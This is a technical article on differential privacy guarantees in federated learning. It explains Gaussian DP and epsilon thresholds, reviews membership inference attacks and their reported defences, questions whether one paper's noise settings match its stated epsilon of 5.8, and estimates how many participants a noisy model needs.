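*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes a real image classifier with a reported epsilon of 8. Epsilon and delta alone suggest that an attack could identify 99.95% of members at 10% false positives, but the actual noise limits it to 61%. The paper recommends reporting $\mu$ instead. This would also make guarantees easier to compare, because epsilons computed at different deltas can't be compared directly. For example, Gaussian noise with $\varepsilon = 8$ at $\delta = 10^{-9}$ is more private than with $\varepsilon = 6$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

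A reader who knows only epsilon and delta can't derive the lower limits. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any such pair with a positive delta, some procedure satisfies the pair but has no finite $\mu$. A federation that adds Gaussian noise and wants to claim the lower limits therefore has to publish $\mu$, or the noise multiplier and the number of rounds. If the server selects participants at random, the trade-off curve is only roughly Gaussian, and a privacy accountant has to find a $\mu$ large enough for the guarantee to hold.

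A moderate $\mu$ can also hide a considerable risk for a few people. Kulynych and Honkela calculate that at $\mu = 1$, an attack can flag members 9 times as often as non-members when it accepts 1% false positives, and 55 times as often at 0.001%. To see what this means when members are rare, take 1,000 people of whom 100 are members, and an attack with 1% false positives. At an epsilon of 1, it flags 2 members and 9 non-members. At 5.8 it flags about 15 members and 9 non-members, so about 62% of its accusations are correct. At 10 it is about 80%. (These figures assume that the guarantee applies directly to each person.)

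The same curve also limits the success of other attacks. Gomez and colleagues interpret the false-positive rate as an attacker's chance of success without the model, and the true-positive rate as an upper limit on its chance with the model. If an attacker could guess a hidden attribute correctly 10% of the time without the model, access to the model could raise this to at most 50% at an epsilon of 5.8.

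### Does protecting a hospital protect its patients?

A participant-level guarantee also covers every record the participant holds, because a record reaches the model only through the update that the noise hides.

However, the guarantee for a single record can be weaker. Removing one record replaces the hospital's update with another, which can shift the sum by $2S$ rather than $S$ if the two updates point in opposite directions. The best accuracy at guessing whether a record was in the data then rises from $\Phi(\mu/2)$ to $\Phi(\mu)$, which is 61%, 90% and 98% for participant-level epsilons of 1, 5.8 and 10. If the published epsilon was calculated with neighbouring datasets defined by replacement, it already includes this doubling.

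Only a very unusual record could reverse a hospital's update in every round. If removing a record moves the clipped update by at most 5% of $S$ each time, the best accuracy of a membership guess at a participant-level epsilon of 5.8 is 51%. Most records in a large hospital may have less influence than that, but participant-level clipping doesn't enforce it. Guaranteeing it requires a separate record-level analysis.

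Even a small epsilon does not prevent inferences from facts about the population. As Kazan and colleagues note, if a study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, an insurer will think differently about a smoker whether or not the smoker took part. Near and Darais (2023) write in their draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you." It limits how much more someone can infer because your data was included.

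The guarantee also weakens when several participants hold related records. When two hospitals treat the same patient, removing that patient can change both updates, by up to $4S$ in total. At a participant-level epsilon of 5.8, the limit on accuracy then rises to 99%. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) finds that $\mu$ grows only with $\sqrt{g}$ for a group of $g$ records, but it analyses training in small random batches, where the records mostly fall into different steps. Hospitals that take part in every round don't get this benefit, and for $g$ of them $\mu$ is $g$ times as large.

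Relatives and people who infect one another cause a similar difficulty, since one person's record is evidence about the other's. The difficulty is worse in small datasets. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) assume that an attacker's beliefs about the other people don't depend on the target, but they warn that this assumption may fail in a small dataset if the attacker already knows, say, how many people in it have cancer.

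Differential privacy also does not always hide the properties of a group. Participant-level noise limits what the model reveals about the mix of patients at one hospital, because it protects the hospital as a whole. A record-level guarantee may not limit this, because changing the mix means changing thousands of records. Neither guarantee hides a property that all the hospitals share, such as a high rate of addiction among their patients.

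### How standards bodies and experts read epsilon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) in March 2025. In the earlier draft, Near and Darais called an epsilon of at most 1 a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They considered values from 1 to 20 less clear. Experiments had shown that values near 20 do not always protect people, though they may in some situations. They also argued that the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee hides a person or a single event, matters more than epsilon in many ways.

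Experts disagree about which values of epsilon are acceptable. *We Need a Standard*, a 2025 paper on a proposed privacy label, collected their views and gives a typical range of 0.001 to 20, ideally no more than 4. One expert described values below 1 as high privacy, 1 to 10 as medium and above 10 as "basically no privacy". Another would accept 20 for high-dimensional data, and a third wanted extremely small values.

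Under the Gaussian limits, the "medium" tier runs from 55% to 84% attack accuracy, which seems too wide for one label. The suggested ideal epsilon of 4 corresponds to 68% accuracy, with 8% of members identified at a 1% false positive rate. At an epsilon of 20, an attacker could be right 96% of the time. High dimension doesn't lower that figure, because epsilon doesn't depend on the number of parameters. It may still make the best attack harder to find or carry out, but that has to be tested and can't be inferred from epsilon.

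Organisations often use an epsilon above 1. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists 2.64 for Google's COVID-19 mobility reports and 17.14 for the persons file of the 2020 US census. Apple uses 16 for learning new words from keyboards, according to a list of deployments by the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines. Comparing these numbers without their units would be misleading, because Apple's value is for local noise and covers one user for one day. Thirty days of typing could add up to 480.

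Each epsilon implies exact limits on an attacker's error rates, so the claim in the framework for synthetic data that it is also doubtful whether any epsilon other than 0 has a clear privacy interpretation goes too far mathematically. But a hospital can't determine from those limits whether 60% attack accuracy is acceptable for patients with HIV. Cyffers (2025) similarly argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that the hard part is estimating risk in context, which every rigorous method has to do, and that blaming epsilon for the difficulty pushes decision-makers towards unsafe alternatives.

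### Setting the noise by attack risk

Several recent proposals start from the risk that people are willing to accept and work back to the noise. Kazan and colleagues take a government agency that keeps a list of people with access to a secure database. The agency wants at least 99% confidence that its published statistics won't raise anyone's belief that a given person is on the list by more than 20 percentage points. Whatever the starting belief, the largest possible increase is

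$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon/2} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon/2} + 1},$$

so the agency needs a total epsilon of about 0.81. It can then divide this among twelve monthly releases.

Pathiraja and Reiter let the acceptable increase depend on what the attacker already believes. They compare the odds an attacker would assign to a sensitive fact about a person with and without that person's data. An agency might allow the odds to double when they start at 1, but to increase tenfold when they start at 0.1. It then uses the smallest epsilon that any of its limits requires. This method makes the agency's judgement explicit, but someone still has to defend the limits.

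The noise can also be computed directly from a target attack accuracy, without epsilon, as Ertan and van Dijk (2026) do in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*. They study training on pooled data in which each record is used in one randomly chosen step in every pass through the data. They give a quick formula and an exact calculation, and in their main experiments the exact calculation requires 13% to 20% less noise than the formula.

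If each pass has only one step, every record joins every step, and the mathematics becomes that of hospitals that take part in every round. The exact accuracy is then $\Phi(\sqrt{T}/2z)$. For 100 rounds at $z = 7.9$ this gives 74%, while the quick formula gives 90%, so a small federation should use the exact version. To meet a target accuracy $a$, the noise multiplier has to be

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{2\,\Phi^{-1}(a)} .$$

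For four hospitals and 100 rounds, that means:

| Highest acceptable attack accuracy | $\mu$ | Epsilon at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ | Required $z$ | Noise per parameter in the average of four updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.93 | 40 | $9.9S$ |
| 60% | 0.51 | 2.0 | 20 | $4.9S$ |
| 75% | 1.35 | 6.2 | 7.4 | $1.9S$ |
| 90% | 2.56 | 14 | 3.9 | $1.0S$ |

These limits apply to guesses about whether a hospital's data was used. To guarantee the same limits for a single record in the worst case, the hospitals would need twice the noise.

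Limiting an attacker's accuracy to 75% still allows them to identify 16% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, so a hospital with very sensitive data might prefer to limit the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Either target is easier to explain to a patient or regulator than epsilon. Regulators also have some reason to ask for one, because the European Data Protection Board cites membership inference in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous, as Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) note in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*.

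Many policies still use epsilon, often in its original form without delta. To convert such a policy to Gaussian noise, Kulynych and Honkela recommend setting $\mu$ to about $\varepsilon/5$, or $\varepsilon/3$ if rare events don't matter. A policy of $\varepsilon = 1$ would become $\mu = 0.2$, which allows membership guesses to be up to 54% accurate.

### Should there be one threshold for everyone?

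A fixed epsilon threshold is easy to check and hard to adjust to suit the results. Without one, a team can train its model, find which epsilon gives good accuracy, and then look for reasons to call that epsilon safe. A threshold would also help outsiders judge a vendor's claims. When NIST announced its final guidelines, it noted that the lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use and adopt.

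An epsilon of 1 is the obvious candidate, since it limits the accuracy of a membership guess to 73% whatever the noise. But what an epsilon of 1 means varies with delta and the definition of neighbouring datasets, and the choice also depends on how sensitive the data are. According to *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026), a statistics office should also consider how far it trusts the users and public opinion, and revisit its choice as that opinion changes.

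In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, Desfontaines defends tolerating large values of epsilon. He concedes that they look bad on paper, since an epsilon of 7 could raise an attacker's belief from 10% to over 99%. In his fictional example, a team that predicts the length of hospital stays needs an epsilon of 42 to get a useful model. Better accounting lowers this to 21 per patient, and a finer analysis gives 7 for a single visit and 2 for a single diagnosis. He argues that if the team gave up on differential privacy at this point, it would probably publish anyway, using improvised anonymisation with no proven privacy limit. With differential privacy, the team could also respond to a later attack by lowering epsilon instead of redesigning the system.

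That argument is persuasive when publication will happen regardless, but four hospitals could instead choose, for example, not to train together or not to let anyone outside the federation use the model. The argument also doesn't make a large epsilon reassuring in itself. A NIST blog post observed that no deployed system with a large epsilon had yet suffered a successful privacy attack, but that may be partly because few people have seriously tried.

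A single maximum epsilon for all federations therefore seems too crude, but a default maximum of 1 makes sense when a federation publishes only epsilon and delta. At an epsilon of 3, the general limit on the accuracy of a membership guess is already 95%. A federation that wants to exceed the default should have to publish its $\mu$, say whether the guarantee covers hospitals or records, and state the attack success it considers acceptable.

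## What happened when membership attacks were tested with four participants?

Central noise reduced the accuracy of one well-known attack almost to the level of guessing, but it is unclear how much noise the server added. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022) trained models with four participants, one of which was the attacker. Without a defence, the attacker was right 66% to 75% of the time, depending on the dataset. With central noise at a stated epsilon of 5.8, this fell to between 52% and 55%, and the models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. However, under the usual algorithm, the noise settings printed in the paper would use up an epsilon of 5.8 after a single round of training.

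### How the attack works

*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) introduced the attack. Shokri's earlier attack was designed for outsiders, who see only a model's predictions. A participant in federated learning is a "white-box" attacker, meaning it also has the model's parameters, so it can compute a gradient for any record it chooses. The gradient lists which way and how strongly each parameter would have to change to lower the model's error on that record.

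Training makes these moves for the training records again and again, so their gradients shrink towards zero. A new record's gradient usually stays larger, because the model has never adjusted to that record in particular. The attack uses this difference:

1. The attacker saves the combined model from several rounds.
2. It runs the target record through each saved model and computes the prediction, the error, and the gradient for each layer of the network.
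3. It feeds all of this into a second neural network, which estimates the probability that the record is a member.

The second network learns from examples, so the attacker needs some records whose membership it already knows. In the federated experiments, the number of known members was half the size of one participant's training set, such as 5,000 when each participant had 10,000 records. This assumption favours the attacker, though it may not matter much. When Nasr and colleagues attacked models trained on pooled data, a version of the attack that needed no known members came within about three points of the original.

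Gradients help an attack most when a model has memorised its training data but still predicts well. DenseNet, an image-recognition network with 25.6 million parameters, classified 82% of new images correctly. An attack on its predictions was right 67.7% of the time, and adding gradients raised this to 74.3%. ResNet, with 1.7 million parameters, was less accurate on new images (73%), but the attack with gradients was also less accurate (64.3%).

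On an older network, AlexNet, gradients added only about one point, for a total of 75.1%. AlexNet was right on 99% of its training images and 44% of new ones, so the simple rule from Yeom and colleagues, which guesses "member" whenever the model is right, should score $(99\% + 56\%)/2 = 77.5\%$. The white-box attack was an important advance, but this rule, which needs no gradients and no second network, would have done slightly better on a model from the same paper.

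### Active attacks

So far the attacker has only watched. An active attacker also changes its own model update to provoke a reaction. Before uploading, it moves its copy of the model in the direction that increases the error on the target record $x$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \gamma\,\frac{\partial L_x}{\partial W},$$

where $W$ is the model's parameters, $L_x$ is the error on $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. The server averages this into the shared model. If another participant has $x$ in its data, its training then pushes the error on $x$ sharply back down. If nobody has it, nothing specifically corrects the error, and the gradient on $x$ keeps growing as the attacker repeats the step every round.

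A dishonest server can do the same, and can also isolate a participant by withholding the average. The participant then keeps training its model on its own records alone, so the model memorises more of them.

### Results without a defence

Nasr and colleagues tested three datasets. CIFAR100 consists of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. Purchase100 has 197,324 shopping records, each showing which of 600 products a person bought. Texas100 has 67,330 hospital discharge records with details such as age, diagnosis and cause of injury. Every participant trained for one pass through its data and then sent an update, for 300 rounds on CIFAR100 and 100 on the others. With four participants, the attacks were right this often:

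| | Server, passive | Server, active with isolation | Participant, passive | Participant, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| Texas100 | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |

The server does better because it sees each update separately, while a participant sees only the average. For the same reason, a participant's attack gets weaker as the federation grows. On CIFAR100 with AlexNet, the passive version gave these results:

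| Participants | Attack accuracy | Each participant's share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.0% | 50% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 33% |
| 4 | 76.7% | 25% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 20% |

The attacker's lead over guessing shrinks from 39 points to 17, roughly in proportion to each participant's share. But these four results come from one dataset and one network, and the paper elsewhere reports 73.1% instead of 76.7% for what appears to be the same four-participant attack, so a difference of a few points means little. The participants' data also overlapped, because CIFAR100 is too small to give each of them 30,000 separate training images. With four participants, each image was in more than two of the datasets on average. The attack might weaken faster for hospitals with separate patients.

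The attack's accuracy also depends on which training rounds the attacker observes. The passive server observed only five rounds in each test, because the researchers had limited computing power. It was right 57.4% of the time with rounds 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and 85.1% of the time with rounds 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. Nasr and colleagues suggest that a model learns general features first and the peculiarities of unusual records later. A short training run may therefore leak much less than a long one, even without noise.

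These experiments date from 2019 and used small benchmark models, and by 2024 there were enough newer attacks and defences for Bai and colleagues to survey them. The percentages can't be carried over to a current hospital model, but the experiments do show that averaging over a handful of participants doesn't hide their records.

### The same attack against central noise

Naseri and colleagues reused the attack's published code, the three datasets and the four-participant setup. They looked for a privacy budget that left the model reasonably accurate, chose an epsilon of 5.8 with a delta of $10^{-5}$, and then ran the attack at that setting.

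For comparison, they also tested clipping alone, with a bound of $S = 15$, and clipping plus a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Other researchers had proposed both as protection against participants who sabotage the model, not as privacy defences. The second is often called "weak" differential privacy, since its epsilon is too large to mean anything. The results, all with a participant as the attacker, were:

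| Dataset | Defence | Model accuracy | Passive attack | Active attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | None | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| | Clipping alone | 81% | 72% | 74% |
| | Clipping and weak noise | 76% | 70% | 71% |
| | Central noise, stated epsilon 5.8 | 69% | 58% | 52% |
| Purchase100 | None | 84% | 65% | 68% |
| | Clipping alone | 82% | 64% | 67% |
| | Clipping and weak noise | 74% | 62% | 65% |
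| | Central noise, stated epsilon 5.8 | 70% | 53% | 55% |
| Texas100 | None | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| | Clipping alone | 55% | 62% | 65% |
| | Clipping and weak noise | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| | Central noise, stated epsilon 5.8 | 45% | 54% | 52% |

Clipping alone barely affected the attack. This is expected because a clipped update still points in the same direction and the attacker still receives an exact average. Weak noise reduced the active attack's success by only three to five points, while model accuracy fell by six to ten points. Central noise reduced the active attack's success by 13 to 23 points.

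The paper concludes that the defence works without destroying the model's usefulness, but that depends on what the model is used for. On Purchase100, the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 16% to 30%. On Texas100, the model lost a fifth of its correct predictions, which left it 45% accurate. That is far above chance with 100 classes, but a hospital might not want to use a model that is wrong more often than right.

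The attacks on undefended models reproduce the results of Nasr and colleagues to within two points, but the 82% model accuracy on CIFAR100 is harder to explain. Naseri and colleagues write that they used only AlexNet, and their attack figures match the earlier ones for AlexNet. But Nasr and colleagues reported 44% accuracy for AlexNet and 82% for DenseNet. Naseri and colleagues may have used a different model or reported a different kind of accuracy. Either way, the drop from 82% to 69% isn't a reliable measure of how much noise reduces AlexNet's accuracy.

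### How much a failed attack proves

On CIFAR100 with central noise, the passive attack was right 58% of the time and the active attack 52%, although the active attacker should be stronger because it can do everything the passive attacker does and more. A sensible attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the most important results are the higher of the two accuracies on each dataset, which were 58% on CIFAR100, 55% on Purchase100 and 54% on Texas100.

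Some of the differences may be due to chance. Nasr and colleagues scored their active attack on 100 members and 100 non-members. If Naseri and colleagues used the same numbers (they don't report theirs), guessing would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests. An active attack that scored 55% could therefore be no better than guessing, or it could have a true accuracy of 60%.

The paper also gives only the attack's accuracy, not its true-positive and false-positive rates. An accuracy of 58% could mean that the attack guesses slightly better than chance across many records, or that it identifies 16% of members with no false positives.

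Yeom's rule is right more than 58% of the time when a model is over 16 percentage points more accurate on training records than on new ones. The CIFAR100 model was 69% accurate on new images, so if it was right on more than 85% of its training images, this much simpler attack would have beaten the one that Naseri and colleagues ran. But they don't report the model's training accuracy.

They also describe the protection as better than theory predicts, but theory only limits how accurate attacks can be and doesn't predict how accurate a particular one will be. With Gaussian noise and a participant-level epsilon of 5.8, the worst-case limit on accuracy in guessing whether a single record was used is 90%. The undefended attack was right at most 75% of the time, which is already below that limit, so an epsilon of 5.8 didn't guarantee any reduction in its accuracy.

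The same problem arises when estimating epsilon from the attack's accuracy. Under the general accuracy limit, $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, an attack can reach 58% accuracy only if epsilon is at least $\ln(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.3. Researchers call the privacy loss implied by an attack's success an empirical epsilon. For the undefended CIFAR100 model, 75% accuracy gives about 1.1. But training without noise has no finite epsilon, so 1.1 is far too low, and 0.3 could be just as far off.

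### The server as attacker

Naseri and colleagues did not test the server as an attacker under central noise, because this defence assumes a trusted server. This choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the strongest attacker in their results. Without a defence, the server's membership attack on CIFAR100 was 84% accurate when the server only watched and 91% accurate when it interfered.

Central noise gives no guarantee against that server. It may still make the server's attack harder, because participants train from a noisier model, but this needs to be tested before anyone relies on it. A dishonest server can also use stronger attacks than the 2019 one. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a server that sets weights in the model so that a chosen neuron activates only for the target record. The server can then infer membership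 within one training iteration. If one of four hospitals runs the server, the 52% to 55% in these experiments applies only to attacks by the other three.

### Do the settings give an epsilon of 5.8?

The paper's appendix gives a noise multiplier of $z = 0.8$ for CIFAR100 and $z = 1.1$ for Purchase100, both with $S = 15$. It has no entry for Texas100, and the paper doesn't state how many rounds the membership experiments ran. Naseri and colleagues don't show how they arrived at 5.8, so the calculations below apply the formula of Dong and colleagues to the printed settings and assume that all four participants joined every round.

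At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an epsilon of 5.8 allows a total $\mu$ of about 1.27. Since $\mu = \sqrt{T}/z$, the number of rounds can be at most

$$T = (1.27\,z)^2 .$$

For $z = 0.8$, this is 1.03. One round gives an epsilon of 5.7, and two rounds give 8.6. For $z = 1.1$, it is 1.95, so the budget again covers only one round, since a second would raise epsilon to 5.9. A neural network can't learn much in one or two rounds of federated averaging.

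The algorithm printed in the paper is different, though. The usual version leaves noise with a standard deviation of $zS/4$ in the average of four updates. The printed version adds noise of $zS/q$ directly to the average. With everyone selected ($q = 1$), that is four times as much noise, and four times the noise allows 16 times as many rounds. The budget of 5.8 then lasts about 17 rounds on CIFAR100. (Strictly, 16 rounds have an epsilon of 5.7 and 17 have 5.9.)

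Naseri and colleagues write that they followed the federated setup of the 2019 paper, which had 300 rounds for CIFAR100 and 100 for Purchase100. The two versions of the algorithm compare as follows:

| | CIFAR100, $z = 0.8$ | Purchase100, $z = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm: noise per parameter in the average | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Full rounds within an epsilon of 5.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon after 300 or 100 rounds | 326 | 79 |
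| Printed algorithm: noise per parameter in the average | 12 | 16.5 |
| Full rounds within an epsilon of 5.8 | 16 | 31 |
| Epsilon after 300 or 100 rounds | 37 | 12 |

Whichever version they ran, the figures for the two datasets are inconsistent. Purchase100 has a larger $z$, so it would need nearly twice as many rounds as CIFAR100 to reach the same epsilon, but in the 2019 setup it had only a third as many.

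Selecting participants at random could lower epsilon, and the printed algorithm includes this step. But to keep epsilon near 5.8 for 300 rounds at $z = 0.8$, the server could select each participant in only a few percent of the rounds, by a rough estimate. With four participants, most rounds would then include none of them.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the missing number of rounds does not fully explain the mismatch. It trained a model on photographs of faces to test whether an attacker could infer properties of a participant's data. The paper states that this experiment ran for 300 rounds, and it reports an epsilon of 4.7 for $z = 1.4$ and 8.1 for $z = 0.7$. Neither version of the algorithm reproduces these values. With everyone taking part, the usual version would give about 128 and 411. The version printed in the paper would give 5.6 and 13 for ten participants and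 different values for other federation sizes, but the paper reports the same two epsilons for every size from 5 to 30.

### Could a model learn through that much noise?

The accuracy figures raise a separate doubt because they seem too high for the amount of central noise. Under the usual algorithm, the CIFAR100 settings add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every parameter of the average, which is 500 times the weak noise of 0.006. Under the printed algorithm, the central noise is 2,000 times the weak noise. Yet the weak noise lowered the model's accuracy from 82% to 76%, and the central noise lowered it only to 69%.

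The Purchase100 result is even stranger. The network that Nasr and colleagues describe for this dataset has about 1.3 million parameters. Weak noise on that many parameters forms a vector with a length of about 7, while the average of the clipped updates can have a length of at most 15. This noise is moderate, and accuracy fell from 82% with clipping alone to 74%. With $z = 1.1$, the noise vector would have a length of about 4,700 in every round. Even if every update pointed in the same direction, their sum would take about 100,000 rounds to match the accumulated noise. Yet accuracy supposedly fell by only another four points.

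That comparison is crude, because noise in directions that don't affect the predictions does no harm. But comparing the noise with individual parameters leads to the same conclusion. PyTorch, which the attack code uses, by default starts the weights of a layer with 600 inputs between about −0.04 and 0.04. Random changes of around 4 in each round would completely overwrite them. It is very hard to see how a model with that much noise could classify 70% of records correctly among 100 classes.

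The most likely explanation is that the server added much less noise than the printed settings imply, perhaps because the code scaled it down. The central noise was presumably stronger than the weak noise, since it reduced the model's accuracy more and did more to stop the attack. Epsilon could therefore fall anywhere in a wide range, and nearly all the possible values are huge. If the server added the weak noise to the average of four updates, epsilon would be about 200,000 per round. With ten times that noise, it would still be about 2,200 per round.

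If the noise really was as strong as printed and training stopped when the budget ran out, the comparison has another flaw. The attacks on the undefended model had a full training run to draw on, while those on the noisy model would have had at most a few dozen rounds. Nasr and colleagues found that even the server was right only 57.4% of the time when it observed rounds 5 to 25 of an undefended CIFAR100 run. A participant would probably have done worse. Stopping early could therefore explain part or all of the drop to 52% or 58%. Separating the two effects would require attacking an undefended model that stopped at the same round.

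### What the published record can't settle

Reading the code for the defended runs would probably settle most of these questions, but the paper doesn't link to it. The paper reuses the public attack code from 2019, which doesn't include this defence. The work first appeared as *Toward Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) and went through five versions. The last, from May 2022, still describes an AlexNet with 82% accuracy on CIFAR100. There appears to be no published correction, and no independent replication of the four-participant runs with central noise.

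Without the code or the training logs, nobody can determine how many rounds the models trained for, how much noise the server added to each parameter, or what selection probability went into the privacy accountant. If only the description of the settings is wrong, 5.8 could still be the correct epsilon for the experiments the researchers ran. If the privacy calculation is wrong, the true epsilon could be in the hundreds or thousands.

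A replication would be fairly easy, since the datasets are public and the models are small. It should report the number of rounds, $z$ and $\mu$, and test several epsilons. Naseri and colleagues tested central noise only at an epsilon of 5.8, which they chose because the model was still accurate enough. Even if that value is correct, their results don't show whether the attack would have succeeded at an epsilon of 10 or whether a better attack would have succeeded at 5.8.

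The experiments show that noise can make a 2019 attack by a participant nearly useless in a federation of four, though it noticeably reduces accuracy. They aren't evidence that an epsilon of 5.8 is safe for a hospital group. To guarantee that epsilon over 100 rounds with everyone taking part, the group would need a noise multiplier of about 7.9, roughly seven to ten times the values in the paper's appendix.

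## How many participants does a useful model need?

A neural network trained from scratch probably needs at least several hundred participants before central noise can hide each of them and still leave a useful model. With thousands, the loss of accuracy can be small, and Google's phone keyboards have millions of participants. Four hospitals are far too few, so they have to train a very small model, hide single patients instead of whole hospitals, or accept an epsilon that guarantees little.

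### Noise against signal

To guarantee an epsilon of 5.8 over 100 rounds with everyone taking part, the server needs a noise multiplier of about $z = 7.9$. It adds noise with standard deviation $zS$ to each parameter of the sum, then divides by the number of participants, $K$. If the model has $d$ parameters, the noise in the average is a vector of length about

$$\frac{zS\sqrt{d}}{K}.$$

The useful part, or signal, is the average of the clipped updates. Its length is at most $S$, and it reaches that length only if all the updates point the same way. For a model with one million parameters, the length of the noise is about $1{,}975S$ with four participants and $0.79S$ with 10,000.

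Longer training doesn't improve this as much as one might hope. Over $T$ rounds the signal can add up to $TS$, while independent noise grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. But a longer run at the same epsilon also needs more noise in each round, because $z = \sqrt{T}/\mu$. The two effects cancel, and the best possible ratio of signal to noise over the whole run is

$$\frac{TS}{\sqrt{T}\,zS\sqrt{d}/K} = \frac{K\mu}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

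So the noise is as long as the longest possible signal when the model has $(K\mu)^2$ parameters. Call this the break-even size. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$:

| Participants | Noise in one round (a million parameters, epsilon 5.8) | Noise divided by signal after 100 rounds (same model) | Break-even size at epsilon 5.8 | Break-even size at epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1{,}975S$ | 198 | 26 parameters | 1 parameter |
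| 100 | $79S$ | 7.9 | 16,000 | 700 |
| 1,000 | $7.9S$ | 0.79 | 1.6 million | 70,000 |
| 10,000 | $0.79S$ | 0.08 | 160 million | 7 million |

The feasible model size grows with the square of the number of participants, so ten times as many participants can support a model a hundred times as large. Four hospitals could perhaps fit a risk score with a dozen inputs at an epsilon of 5.8, but they could barely estimate a single number at an epsilon of 1.

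### Why some models survive more noise than this

Noise matters only if it changes the model's predictions, but comparing lengths treats all noise as equally harmful. After 100 rounds with the four hospitals, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about $20S$ along any one direction. If the hospitals' updates all point the same way, they move the model $100S$ in that direction, which is five times the noise's standard deviation. The damage comes from the other 999,999 directions, which have the same noise and no signal.

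In a large network, many of those directions may barely affect the output. If only 10,000 of the million matter, the harmful part of the noise is a tenth as long, and 100 participants would be about enough at an epsilon of 5.8. Training can also undo some of the damage, because participants start each round from the noisy model and their next updates counteract the noise where it has raised the error.

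The noise is also proportional to $S$. A model that already works may need only small updates, so $S$ can be small. The noise may then be too small relative to the existing weights to harm the model, even if it has a much larger norm than the signal.

However, the table assumes that every update has the full length $S$ and the same direction. Updates from hospitals with different patients will point in different directions and partly cancel. The break-even size is therefore only a rough guide, and finding the real limit requires experiments.

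### Handwritten digits with 100 to 10,000 participants

Geyer and colleagues ran the clearest test of federation size. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, and kept epsilon at 8:

| Participants | Delta | Rounds | Average number taking part per round | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, without noise | none | 380 | 100 | 97% |
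| 100 | $10^{-3}$ | 11 | 50 | 78% |
| 1,000 | $10^{-5}$ | 54 | 220 | 92% |
| 10,000 | $10^{-6}$ | 412 | 508 | 96% |

Every participant had 600 images. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so 100 participants used them all, and larger federations had to repeat them. The larger federations had no new images to learn from, so their models were presumably better because more participants allowed weaker noise in the average and longer training.

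The comparison favours the smallest federation because the deltas differ. The delta with 100 participants was 1,000 times as large as with 10,000, and the privacy budget still ran out after 11 rounds. At a delta of $10^{-6}$, the server would have had to stop training even sooner or add more noise, and accuracy would probably have been below 78%.

Geyer and colleagues argue that 78% is still worth having, because it is much better than any participant could do alone. They suggest that several hundred hospitals could train a model this way. But most of their participants had images of only two digits, so a model trained by one participant could never learn the other eight. A hospital usually sees patients with most of the conditions it wants to predict, and its own model is a much stronger competitor. Before joining, it should compare the noisy shared model with what it can train by itself.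 (It could also use the shared model as a starting point and continue training privately, as Geyer and colleagues propose.)

They also got better results from the same privacy budget by raising the number of participants per round during training. Early on, the participants' updates are large and similar, so a small group represents everyone quite well. Later the updates shrink and diverge, and the server needs a larger group. This is useful with 1,000 participants, but four hospitals have little room to vary the number.

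### A federation of five that failed to train

In *CERBERUS*, Naseri, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked at companies that want to predict cyberattacks. Their recurrent neural network predicts the next security event on a computer from the sequence of events before it. The data came from 5,419 organisations that used the same intrusion-prevention product.

For the membership tests, the data were pooled and split at random among two to five organisations, one of which was the attacker. With no defence in place, the 2019 attack by Nasr and colleagues was right 78% of the time with two organisations, 72% with three, 58% with four and 54% with five. Another attack, which learns from imitation training records it generates, was right 75% of the time with two and 69% with three.

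The researchers then tried central noise, and the model didn't converge, meaning training never settled on a good solution. They think this was probably because noise makes training unstable when there are few participants, and because a complex model in a small federation needs a lot of noise. They conclude that central differential privacy is probably ineffective for small federations.

A calculation supports this. The model takes up about 30 megabytes, or roughly 7.5 million parameters if each uses four bytes. The paper gives no epsilon for the membership test, but it uses 3.8 in a separate test of sabotage by participants. With that epsilon and five organisations, the noise over a whole run would be about 600 times as long as the longest possible signal.

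Even thousands of organisations didn't make the noise cheap. In the sabotage test, which used the full federation of 5,419, central noise at an epsilon of 3.8 lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 55%. By the formula above, the noise would have been a little over half as long as the signal at best. (Both accuracies come from runs in which about 1% of the participants were trying to corrupt the model, so they may not apply to an honest federation.)

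### Why did four participants succeed elsewhere?

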